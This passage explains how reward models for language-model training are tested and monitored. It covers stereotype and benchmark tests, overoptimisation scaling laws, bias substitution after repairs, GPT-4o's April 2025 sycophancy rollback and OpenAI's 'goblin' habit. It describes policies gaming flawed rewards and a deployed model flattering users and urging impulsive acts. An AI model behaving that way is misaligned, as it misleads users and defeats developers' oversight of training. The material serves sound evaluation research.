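A paired test checks which of two outputs scores higher, but the size of the gap also matters. Suppose the correct dose adds 0.2 to the score and a friendly opening adds 0.5. The model passes every dose pair, yet a friendly answer with the wrong dose outscores a plain answer with the right one. Developers therefore also need pairs in which the harmful output has some other feature the model might reward. Fein and colleagues' maths test does this for length by pairing a long correct answer with a short wrong one.

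### Paired tests for stereotypes

Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, apparently a revised version of *Misaligned by Reward*, turned existing datasets on social harms into paired tests. They ran these on 27 models and studied five strong ones in detail. One test sets a sentence that continues a story with a stereotype against one that continues it with the opposite. For a Skywork model with 8 billion parameters, their figures work out as follows:

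| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Stereotype scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 64% |
| Profession | 827 | 58% |
| Race | 976 | 43% |
| Religion | 78 | 40% |
| All | 2,123 | 51% |

The total looks almost neutral only because the errors cancel out. Of the study's 16 models built purely as reward models, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes, 12 favoured stereotypes about professions, and none significantly favoured the opposite. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) also found that reward models can systematically reward harmful stereotypes and match the opinions of several demographic groups poorly.

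Two tests that seem to measure the same bias can give different results. Another of Ghazaryan and Dönmez's tests changes only the pronoun in a sentence, for example from "he" to "she". ArmoRM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, showed almost no preference between the two versions. But in the story test it scored the gender stereotype higher in about two-thirds of pairs, more often than the other four models. A developer who ran only the pronoun test would have missed this bias.

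The wording of the prompt also affects the results. Adding an explicit instruction to complete the sentence changed between 9% and 32% of the individual verdicts in the pronoun test. In a test where the more pleasant of two situations should score higher, the five models got between 42% and 59% right, close to guessing. When the prompt asked for a pleasant situation, they got between 69% and 79% right. The low scores came largely from how the test posed the question, so developers should try several wordings before concluding that a model is faulty.

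Avoiding stereotypes can lead a model to prefer irrelevant text. InternLM2-7B, the model that avoided stereotypes most overall, scored an irrelevant sentence above a relevant but stereotypical one in 56% of pairs. Adding an explicit instruction to continue the story reduced this to about 13%, but the model then slightly favoured stereotypes.

All of these datasets are in English, and nobody trained a policy against the models to see whether the stereotypes carried over.

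### Benchmarks

Public benchmarks let developers compare reward models without building their own tests. *RewardBench* (2024) has prompts on chat, reasoning and safety, each with one chosen and one rejected answer, so random guessing scores 50%. But *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results when the models were used in training.

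*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, and Fein and colleagues later used it to check their corrections. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them real user requests that had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. In most domains, a model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. The table compares the paper's highest-scoring model, a Skywork model with 8 billion parameters, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro acting as a judge.

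| Domain | Prompts | What the correct answer does | Skywork | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Contains no factual errors | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Maths | 183 | Reaches the right result | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | Helps or refuses as appropriate | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the actual question | 98.4 | 80.5 |
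| Ties | 102 | Is one of several correct answers | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | | | 84.1 | 79.5 |

The ties domain has questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The scoring checks whether every correct answer outscores every wrong one, and whether the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. Suppose red scores 3.0, green 2.2 and brown 1.8. The order is right, but the 0.4 gap between green and brown is smaller than the 0.8 gap between red and green, so training would push a policy towards red more strongly than away from brown.

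Gemini 2.5 Pro is no longer a current model, and newer ones may be better judges. The Skywork model still led the public ranking when Fein and colleagues wrote in 2026, and the top five were about 5 points apart. Small differences in this ranking mean little. The precise instructions domain has 160 prompts, so a score of 66.3% there has a margin of error of about 7 points. The final average weights every domain equally, so each of those prompts counts three times as much as a prompt in the focus domain.

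The benchmark predicts some uses well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers on tests of maths, knowledge, coding and instruction following. The correlation between a model's benchmark score and the quality of its picks was 0.87.

Benchmark scores predict the results of training much less well. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same starting policy, which scored 54.1 on a set of nine tasks. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, about as good as one trained with direct preference optimisation, which scored 60.3 on the same tasks. But some high-scoring reward models barely improved the policy. These had been built on a different base model from the policy's, or fitted to different prompts from those used in its training. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the recipe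 of a high-scoring model instead of using the model itself. Developers can use a benchmark to rule out bad reward models but not to choose between good ones, partly because the benchmark's answers don't come from the policy they will train.

A high benchmark score doesn't rule out particular harms either. Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared 24 models' scores on the original RewardBench with their own results for those models. RewardBench scores had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy on safety, moral norms and ethics, and 0.56 with avoiding racial stereotypes. The correlation with avoiding gender stereotypes was −0.37, which was not statistically significant. The correlation for racial stereotypes disappeared among models built on the same family of language models, so the choice of base model seems to matter more than the benchmark score.

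### Distances between reward functions

Developers may also want to know how far a new reward model differs from an old one, or from a reward that they wrote by hand for a simulator. Subtracting the scores doesn't work, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt has no effect on training. EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) removes such differences first. For single replies, it amounts to subtracting each prompt's average score, calculating the correlation ρ between the two sets of scores, and converting it to a distance:

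distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 when the two models agree up to scale, about 0.71 when their scores are unrelated, and 1 when they are exact opposites.

For a system that takes a series of actions, more changes are harmless. Developers can pay a bonus for reaching a promising state and charge it back when the system leaves, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to s′ without changing which policy is best. EPIC cancels any such bonus by replacing the reward R(s, a, s′) with

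R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where S, A and S′ are states and actions drawn at random from fixed distributions, with the same distribution for S and S′. Because the draws ignore how the environment works, the average can include moves that could never happen, and disagreements about those moves then affect the distance.

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances between two reward functions that use the environment's real transition probabilities. One version replaces each reward with the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than what a fixed policy would do on average. It then scales both sets of advantages to length 1 and measures the distance between them. With any STARC distance, a policy that does at least as well as another under the second reward can be worse under the first by at most U × distance,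 as a share of the range of values that policies can achieve. U is a constant that depends on the environment.

The guarantee can be too loose to help. Suppose a prompt has 10,000 ordinary answers, half of which score +1 and half −1 under both models. One harmful answer scores −3 under the first model and +3 under the second. The correlation is 0.998 and the EPIC distance is 0.03, which suggests the models agree closely. But the best policy under the second model always produces the harmful answer, which is the worst possible result under the first. The STARC distance is about 0.06, so U must be at least 17 and the guarantee rules nothing out. A STARC distance based on the largest single disagreement would be at its maximum for these two models, but calculating it would require finding that one answer.

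Both distances also ignore scale, which matters under a KL penalty. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so two models at distance zero can produce different policies. Developers also can't tell from either distance which model is right. The distances are most useful in small simulated environments, where a trusted reward exists and developers can list every state, or for detecting when refitting has changed a model more than expected.

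### Reading out what a model values

Another group of methods describes what a reward model favours without a list of suspected faults. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, present OpenAI's version, called ARGO, which searches for a written rubric that reproduces the model's choices. It repeats four steps:

1. A language model writes candidate rubrics.
2. An AI judge applies each rubric to pairs of outputs, and the researchers measure how closely its preferences match the reward model's.
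3. Reinforcement learning makes the rubric writer more likely to produce rubrics that match well.
4. The results of earlier attempts go into the next prompt.

Sodhi and colleagues applied this to reward models fitted to two groups of people. Population A resembled ordinary ChatGPT users, and population B consisted of experts who knew more about OpenAI's policies. The rubric for A ranked relevance and concrete results above accuracy, with concrete results "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also included a preference for accepting the user's premise and for a confident tone. The rubric for B gave more weight to accuracy, following instructions exactly and keeping refusals short. The two groups also saw different prompts and answers, so the contrast may not come only from their preferences.

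A third reward model scored the appearance of web pages. Its rubric gave most weight to content, layout and typography. In one example, the model gave the higher score to the better-looking of two pages, although that page's buttons were broken. Raters had compared the pages by appearance, so this is a specification failure. Sodhi and colleagues suggest adding a separate reward for whether a page works.

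The rubrics are only approximate. For population A, the best ones reached about 76% agreement on new pairs, compared with about 64% for rubrics fitted to the users' own choices. A rubric can also match the model's choices while rewarding a different feature. If accurate answers are usually well organised, a rubric that rewards organisation will agree with a model that rewards accuracy. Developers can check for a suspected bias towards a feature by building pairs that differ only in that feature. Sodhi and colleagues add that it is unclear whether editing a rubric and training against it would change a policy's behaviour as intended.

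*From Constitutions to Control* makes the explanation part of the reward by splitting the reward into items taken from a written list of principles. It also restricts the sign of each undesirable behaviour's coefficient, so the fit could not reward flattery even if labellers happened to like it. The restriction covers only the behaviours on the list.

A more direct method is to choose a question, such as "What is the best thing in the world?", score every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary as a complete answer, and read the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. With a vocabulary of 128,000 entries, this takes 128,000 scores per question. Two-entry answers would take over 16 billion, so a complete search is practical only for single-entry answers. A high score for a single word also doesn't show how that word would affect the score of a paragraph.

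Word scores can still reveal influences that did not come from the labellers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten open reward models using word lists from psychology. Models built on Llama favoured words about agency, such as achievement and control, while models built on Gemma favoured words about relationships. The difference remained when the two kinds of model were fitted to the same preference data in the same way, and the researchers traced it to the original language models. The choice of base model therefore has some effect on what the reward favours.

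Developers can also check what information a reward model's activations contain. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Preference Representations*, kept reward models fixed and trained a simple classifier on their activations for each of six qualities. The classifier told harmful answers from harmless ones 90.9% of the time with one model and 54.5% with another, although the two models' averages over all six qualities were much closer, at 79.6% and 74.4%. Low accuracy suggests that the activations contain little information about harm, but high accuracy is less informative because the reward score may give that information little weight. Wang and colleagues report that results on their benchmark correlate strongly with how well policies perform after reinforcement learning.

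### Searching for failures with the model's own scores

The tests so far depend on examples that someone chose or on a summary of the model's behaviour. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) presents REFORM, a method that uses the reward model's own scores to find examples of two kinds of error.

To find good answers that score too low, the method starts with a policy trained on people's preferences. At each step, it picks a word from those the policy rates most likely to come next, choosing one that gives a low reward while keeping the text fluent. Because every word is likely under a policy trained to give good answers, the answer should still be good. To find bad answers that score too high, the method trains a policy on the same preferences reversed and picks likely words that give a high reward.

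A generated answer counts as a failure if it is good but scores below the original rejected answer, or if it is bad but scores above the original preferred answer. Pathmanathan and Huang searched for such failures around the 5% of training pairs that the model ranked most confidently, added them to the data with the correct labels, and refitted the model. This increased the number of pairs in one dataset from 42,537 to 46,790.

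Pathmanathan and Huang then changed test answers in four ways: padding them, capitalising harmful words, repeating harmful phrases and misspelling harmful words. The refitted models generally lost less accuracy than the originals, though they did slightly worse on capitalisation. In the version published in 2026, Pathmanathan and Huang put the average improvement in robustness at 35% to 45%. Accuracy on unchanged pairs fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on one dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on the other, but each dataset had only 512 test pairs, so these drops could be due to chance. Policies trained using the refitted models' scores were about as fluent as before and, according to an AI judge, slightly less harmful.

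The search finds model-specific failures that nobody would have thought to list, but it doesn't explain them and can't find them all. It also relies on the two policies to produce answers that really are good or bad. The researchers checked this with AI judges instead of people, and suggest having people label the examples before adding them to the data. A policy that learned from the same labels may share their mistakes. If labellers liked confident wrong answers, the supposedly good policy will write some, and without the new labels REFORM would train the reward model to score them even higher.

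## Training against the score and checking the result

A reward model can pass its tests and still train a bad policy. The tests measure how accurately it scores a fixed set of outputs, but training makes the highest-scoring outputs more common, including any that the model overrates.

Suppose a reward model scores all answers to a prompt equally and correctly, except for one bad answer that scores 5 points above the rest. The starting policy produces this answer once in 1,000 attempts, so a test on 300 of the policy's answers would miss it 74% of the time. Training with a KL penalty of weight β multiplies the odds of the bad answer by e^(5/β). With β = 1, its share rises from 0.1% to about 13%. With β = 0.5, it rises to about 96%.

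Developers can run into the same problem without training the policy. In best-of-n sampling, they draw n answers and keep the one with the highest score. With n = 1,000, they would keep the bad answer 63% of the time.

### How the gain rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of outputs and trained smaller proxy models on most of those labels. They then optimised outputs against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

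Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. For best-of-n sampling, the gain in gold score followed

gain = d(a − bd)

where a is the rate of improvement at the start and b determines how quickly it wears off. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and disappears at twice that distance. With a = 1 and b = 0.1:

| d | KL divergence | Gain in gold score |
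|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1.88 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 7.5 | 56.25 | 1.88 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 |
| 12 | 144 | −2.4 |

The proxy's score keeps rising roughly in proportion to d, so a developer who watched only that score would see no sign of trouble.

Whether this matters in practice depends on b. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which grows so slowly with n that reaching the peak in the table would take about 200 billion samples per prompt. If b were 0.25, the peak would come at d = 2, which takes about 147 samples.

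Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict their results up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, they found a slightly different curve:

gain = d(a − b ln d)

Here the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks. Reinforcement learning also moved the policy much further for the same gain, so a KL divergence that is safe for one method may not be safe for another.

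Larger proxies and more data both reduced overoptimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than guessing. Policy size mattered less than one might expect, as policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

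Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls mostly because of outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data, where a feature such as length may no longer indicate quality. Random error alone would not explain the fall. If a proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance, the gold score rises half as much as the proxy and never drops.

The gold model defines the right answer in these experiments, so they can't measure any gap between labels and what people want, and so they probably understate the problem.

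### What later experiments added

Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model but still leads to overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits policies trained directly on comparisons, with GPT-4 judging the outputs. The curve's error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length during training did not stop the decline in judged quality and may have made it worse.

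Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far developers should optimise with a given amount of data. In their simplified model, the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence,

gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the best of N normal draws lies roughly √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average.

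Suppose p is 1% and developers have 300,000 comparisons. The data then cap the gain at about 4.2σ, and a KL divergence above 8.7 can't raise that cap. With 100 times as many comparisons, the cap rises only to about 5.2σ. The practical advice is to let the KL limit grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, which means stopping training sooner when data is scarce.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the gain depends on the amount of data, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score each proxy could reach. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation and ln M explained 99.0%, so the two fit almost equally well. Without label noise, √(ln M) had a clearer advantage for the larger proxies.

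The experiments selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy. The theorem also assumes that the reward of one response gives no information about another's, so a reward model that generalises well could exceed the theorem's limit. The same assumption weakens the bound of Marklund and colleagues.

### Low test error and high regret

A policy's regret is how much less true reward it earns than the best available policy. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove that a low enough average error on test data guarantees low regret, but that no fixed level is low enough in every case. They attribute this mainly to the change in the distribution of outputs during training.

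Suppose true rewards run from 0 to 1 and a reward model's average error on test outputs is 0.001. An answer that makes up one in 1,000 of those outputs could account for all of the error, so it could be worthless and still get a perfect score. To guarantee that no answer's score is off by more than 0.1, the average error must be at most 0.1 times the share of the rarest answer. If that share is one in a million, the limit is one ten-millionth.

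A language model can produce answers far rarer than that, so developers can't realistically reach the guarantee by reducing the test error. This is still an estimation failure, because enough labels would cover the rare answers, but it would take a very large number of them.

### When a KL penalty fails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that whether a KL penalty protects against a reward model's errors can depend on how often those errors are extremely large.

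The score is U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. When the scores under the starting policy are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the starting policy is arbitrarily close to zero.

Such a policy produces outputs with enormous scores, but only rarely. Suppose it produces outputs that score above t with probability 1/t, and otherwise behaves like the starting policy. This raises the average score by at least about 1. The table shows the KL divergence when the starting policy's chance of scoring above t is 1/t³ (heavy-tailed) and when it is e^(−t) (not heavy-tailed).

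| Threshold t | Share of outputs above t after training | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 1.00 |

If the error in the score is heavy-tailed, the policy can raise its average score while staying very close to the starting policy, by very rarely producing outputs whose scores are far too high. If the true value is light-tailed, a policy this close to the starting policy can't be much better, so nearly all the gain in score is error.

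If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, the true value rises without limit as the penalty weakens. Real reward models didn't behave this way in Gao and colleagues' experiments, where the gold score fell. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors in those experiments depended on the true value.

An example from Kwa and colleagues shows why it matters that scoring errors are independent of quality. In the example, quality follows a standard normal distribution. Scores have normal errors with variance 4 when quality is within one standard deviation of the average, and no error otherwise. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but only mediocre answers can have large errors, so selecting for higher and higher scores eventually selects mediocre answers. Kwa and colleagues put the limiting quality at 0. A direct calculation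 gives 1, which is one standard deviation above average, but in either case quality stops improving.

They also checked two open reward models for heavy tails. The larger model's scores on 16,000 chatbot responses were roughly normally distributed. They then searched for text with unusually high scores. A policy that output the best text from this search 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 but gain only about 0.02 in average score. This is some evidence that heavy tails are not the usual problem, although both models are small and the search covered a tiny part of the possible text.

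Capping the reward removes heavy tails, but it also removes the policy's incentive to distinguish between outcomes beyond the cap. This would be a serious flaw in an agent that trades shares and has to account for rare, huge losses.

### Repairs that move a bias

Developers who notice that a policy is exploiting one feature usually try to remove that feature from the reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can make the policy exploit something else. Several of the researchers also worked on the bias tests and corrections in *One Bias After Another*.

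They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, against a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters and subtracted a penalty for length:

reward = score − λ · (number of tokens) / 100

They ran the training four times at each of three values of λ. The table compares no penalty with the largest one.

| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
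| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty had the intended effect on length, and accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, but the policy became more confident and much less accurate on open-ended questions. A developer who checked only length and the multiple-choice test would have missed these problems and called the repair a success.

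Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. The mechanism is less certain. Lamparth and colleagues think the policy began earning reward through confidence instead of length, which fits earlier evidence that reward models give hedged answers lower scores. Shorter answers may also have left less room for caveats or for working out the answer, which could have lowered accuracy even if the policy had not made that switch.

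Lamparth and colleagues classify repairs by comparing two policies, one trained with the original reward and one with the repaired reward. They check whether the true reward changed and whether any unwanted feature changed besides the one the repair targeted.

| True reward | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful repair | Contaminated success |
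| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

A separate label, audit-distribution sensitivity, applies to repairs whose outcome depends on which outputs developers used to estimate the bias. The length penalty is a case of harmful bias substitution if accuracy on the trivia questions is a fair measure of true reward.

### Why a fixed test can't identify a successful repair

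Developers test a reward model on a fixed set of prompts and outputs, called the audit distribution. The outputs the policy produces after training form the policy-induced distribution. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from the audit distribution alone can always distinguish a successful repair from a contaminated success, a bias substitution or an overcorrection, even if developers know the true reward of every output in the audit.

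The proof changes only the starting policy and keeps the audit, reward model, repair and true reward the same. In a simple version, a score adds accuracy, length and confidence with equal weights, but only accuracy matters. A repair removes length from the score. Under the starting policy, the three features are jointly normal, each with a standard deviation of 1, and β = 1.

Training with the original score raises the average of each feature by the sum of its correlations with all three features, counting its correlation with itself as 1. Removing length from the score subtracts the feature's correlation with length from that sum. The effect of removing length therefore depends on how length correlates with accuracy and confidence in the starting policy's answers.

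| Correlation of length with accuracy | Correlation of length with confidence | Effect of repair on accuracy | Effect of repair on confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | 0 | Successful repair |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| +0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | Harmful bias substitution |
| +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | Overcorrection |

A benchmark made from other models' outputs gives the same result in all four rows, because neither its outputs nor their scores depend on the starting policy.

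The theorem doesn't rule out an audit that samples from the starting policy. In this example, such an audit would reveal the correlations and so predict the outcome. But intensive training favours outputs too rare to appear in an ordinary sample, so the audit works best when the policy stays close to where it started. The labels also depend on β. In the last two rows, longer answers tended to be more accurate, so rewarding length had helped, and a lower β might recover the lost accuracy.

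A second theorem shows that developers can tell the outcomes apart if they instead measure the true reward and the level of every unwanted feature in the outputs of both trained policies. This follows almost directly from the definitions, so the theorem is mainly useful as a list of what to check. In practice, developers have to replace the true reward with fresh judgements or known answers. They can also check only the features on their list, so they can't rule out that the bias has moved to an unlisted one.

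### What published repairs report

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on repairing biases in preference learning and found none that reported enough evidence to establish a successful repair, though many of the repairs may have worked. In five of the works, the true reward fell in at least one setting. Twelve others reported that the trained policy improved but did not measure a stated list of other unwanted features. The remaining 13 did not measure the change in true reward on the policy's own outputs.

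They also retested two methods on five reward models, using best-of-n sampling. One method fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it from the score. On a set of general requests, this reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Those correlations pool answers to different prompts, but best-of-n sampling compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four newer reward models all ended up favouring shorter answers, and for three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before the adjustment. On maths problems, accuracy fell by 3.6 points in one case.

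The other method, the correction by Fein and colleagues, removes a direction from the reward model's activations. It still improved results for four of the five reward models.

Length can also be related to flattery. The researchers examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average, after accounting for the model and the prompt. A length penalty might therefore encourage flattery, although the training experiment found no significant change in how often the policy gave in to users.

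Lamparth and colleagues recommend a more demanding check for anyone who repairs a reward model:

- Use the repaired model for best-of-n sampling or a short training run, starting from at least two policies built on different base models.
- Measure the true reward, or a good substitute, on the resulting outputs.
- Track at least length, confidence and sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users.
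- Report how much the repair changed the overall scale of the scores, because a change of scale acts like a change in β.

Training a policy against a reward model and checking the result takes far more compute than running a benchmark. Best-of-n sampling needs less because it requires no training, but it may not move the policy as far as reinforcement learning would.

### GPT-4o's flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI gave a fuller explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

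OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and spent the next two days watching how people used it and what they reported. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong, so they changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The investigation pointed to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down often means an answer was bad, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made the problem worse in some cases.

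Results on OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good before release, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, mostly because of its tone, but nobody reported sycophancy as such. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive user data than to the testers' doubts and released the update.

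The trial could not have been an independent check because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward. It also used usage patterns and users' choices between answers. If users reward flattery, a flattering model does well both in training and in the trial. OpenAI also concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, the weakness that Liang and colleagues found in shoppers' immediate ratings.

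OpenAI published this account within a week and called it an early assessment. The company gave no measurements of how much each change contributed, so the case is good evidence that the tests failed but weaker evidence about the exact cause. OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

### The goblins

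OpenAI's models later developed a harmless habit that left much clearer evidence. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025 that the model was too familiar with them. OpenAI looked for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had noticed several mentions of goblins and gremlins asked OpenAI to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem alarming at the time.

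Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and staff looked at where they appeared. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality that told the model to be playful. Nerdy responses made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per response with Nerdy as without it.

The playful instructions alone might have explained this, so OpenAI examined the training rewards. It used its coding tool, Codex, to compare outputs for the same task that did and did not contain the creature words. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. OpenAI does not give the number of datasets, but the comparison is much better evidence than a rise in word counts because it holds the task fixed.

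Goblins also appeared without the Nerdy instructions, where that reward did not apply. OpenAI tracked mentions of them through training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the instructions. The habit had spread beyond the Nerdy condition, and OpenAI's explanation includes a feedback loop in which the model's outputs, including some with goblins, became examples for later training. The training examples for GPT-5.5 contained many references to goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

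OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training, so the company added an instruction to Codex as a temporary fix. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction told the model never to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

People noticed the habit by reading outputs. No evaluation score had dropped and no training measurement had jumped, and finding the cause took several model releases. A harmful habit that spread the same way could be harder to find if it had no distinctive word to count.

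### Monitoring a training run

Developers can look for these problems during training instead of waiting for users to find them. The procedure below combines the checks that would have helped in these cases. Its numbers are examples, not established standards.

1. **Before training, record a baseline.** Set aside prompts that neither the reward model nor the policy has seen. Measure the starting policy on them, and decide which results will stop the run.
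2. **At each checkpoint, collect fresh judgements of the policy's own outputs.** Have labellers compare them with outputs from the best earlier checkpoint, without knowing which is which. Don't use these labels to fit the reward model.
3. **Track several features at once.** Include length, stated confidence, agreement with users who are wrong, and refusals. Report them separately for each personality or type of task, and include conditions where a given reward does not apply.
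4. **Measure outcomes that the reward doesn't use.** Check factual answers against known facts, run code on hidden tests, and ask some users later whether the advice worked.
5. **Have people read samples and record anything odd.** Give them the authority to pause the run even if they can't yet name the problem.

A list of features would not have included goblins, so developers should also compare how often every word appears before and after training. If a word appears once in 10,000 responses, a 175% increase would raise its count in a sample of 100,000 responses from 10 to about 27. Some words will increase that much by chance, but people can quickly read a list of the largest changes.

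The stopping rules also have to allow for chance. With 1,000 comparisons, a checkpoint that is no worse than the earlier one would win less than 46.9% of the time in only about 2.5% of tests. Over 20 checkpoints, though, the risk of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Requiring two bad results in a row cuts this to about 1% if the tests are independent, but it means training for one more checkpoint after a real decline begins.

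A reasonable set of rules would be to stop when:

- the reward rises but the policy loses to the best earlier checkpoint twice in a row;
- an independent outcome, such as factual accuracy, falls by more than an agreed amount;
- a tracked feature moves outside its agreed range and nobody can explain why;
- the KL divergence reaches a limit based on earlier runs with a similar amount of data.

The last rule is useful mainly as a backstop, because a small KL divergence does not guarantee good behaviour.

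Developers who choose the checkpoint with the best held-out results are optimising for those results, so the chosen policy will look slightly better than it is. A final set of prompts and labellers, used only once, gives a fairer estimate.

After stopping, developers can return to the best checkpoint, label some of the later outputs, and refit the reward model before continuing. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds b · d · ln k to the final gain, or about 0.7 with b = 0.1, d = 5 and four rounds. They did not test this estimate, which assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up. Refitting can't help if the new labellers share the old ones' blind spot. If users keep preferring flattery, for example, developers need to change the question they ask or rely on a different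 outcome before resuming training.

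## How specifying a reward differs from saying what is good for a person

If users keep preferring flattery, a reward model that predicts their preferences more accurately will reward more of it. Even a perfect prediction of what people prefer doesn't show whether getting it improves their welfare, which is philosophers' term for how well a person's life goes for that person.

### Three theories of welfare

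Suppose Daniel quarrels with his sister and asks a chatbot whether he was right. He was wrong, but the chatbot tells him he was right. He feels better, goes back to the chatbot often and never apologises, and his sister stops calling. Whether the chatbot harmed him depends partly on what welfare is. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit sorted the main theories of welfare into three groups.

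| Theory | What makes a life go well | A harm that critics say it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Pleasure and the absence of suffering | A betrayal that the victim never discovers |
| Desire satisfaction | Getting what one wants | A deprivation so old that the person no longer wants anything better |
| Objective list | Goods such as friendship, health and knowledge, whether or not the person wants them | The emptiness of a life that has all these goods but leaves the person cold |

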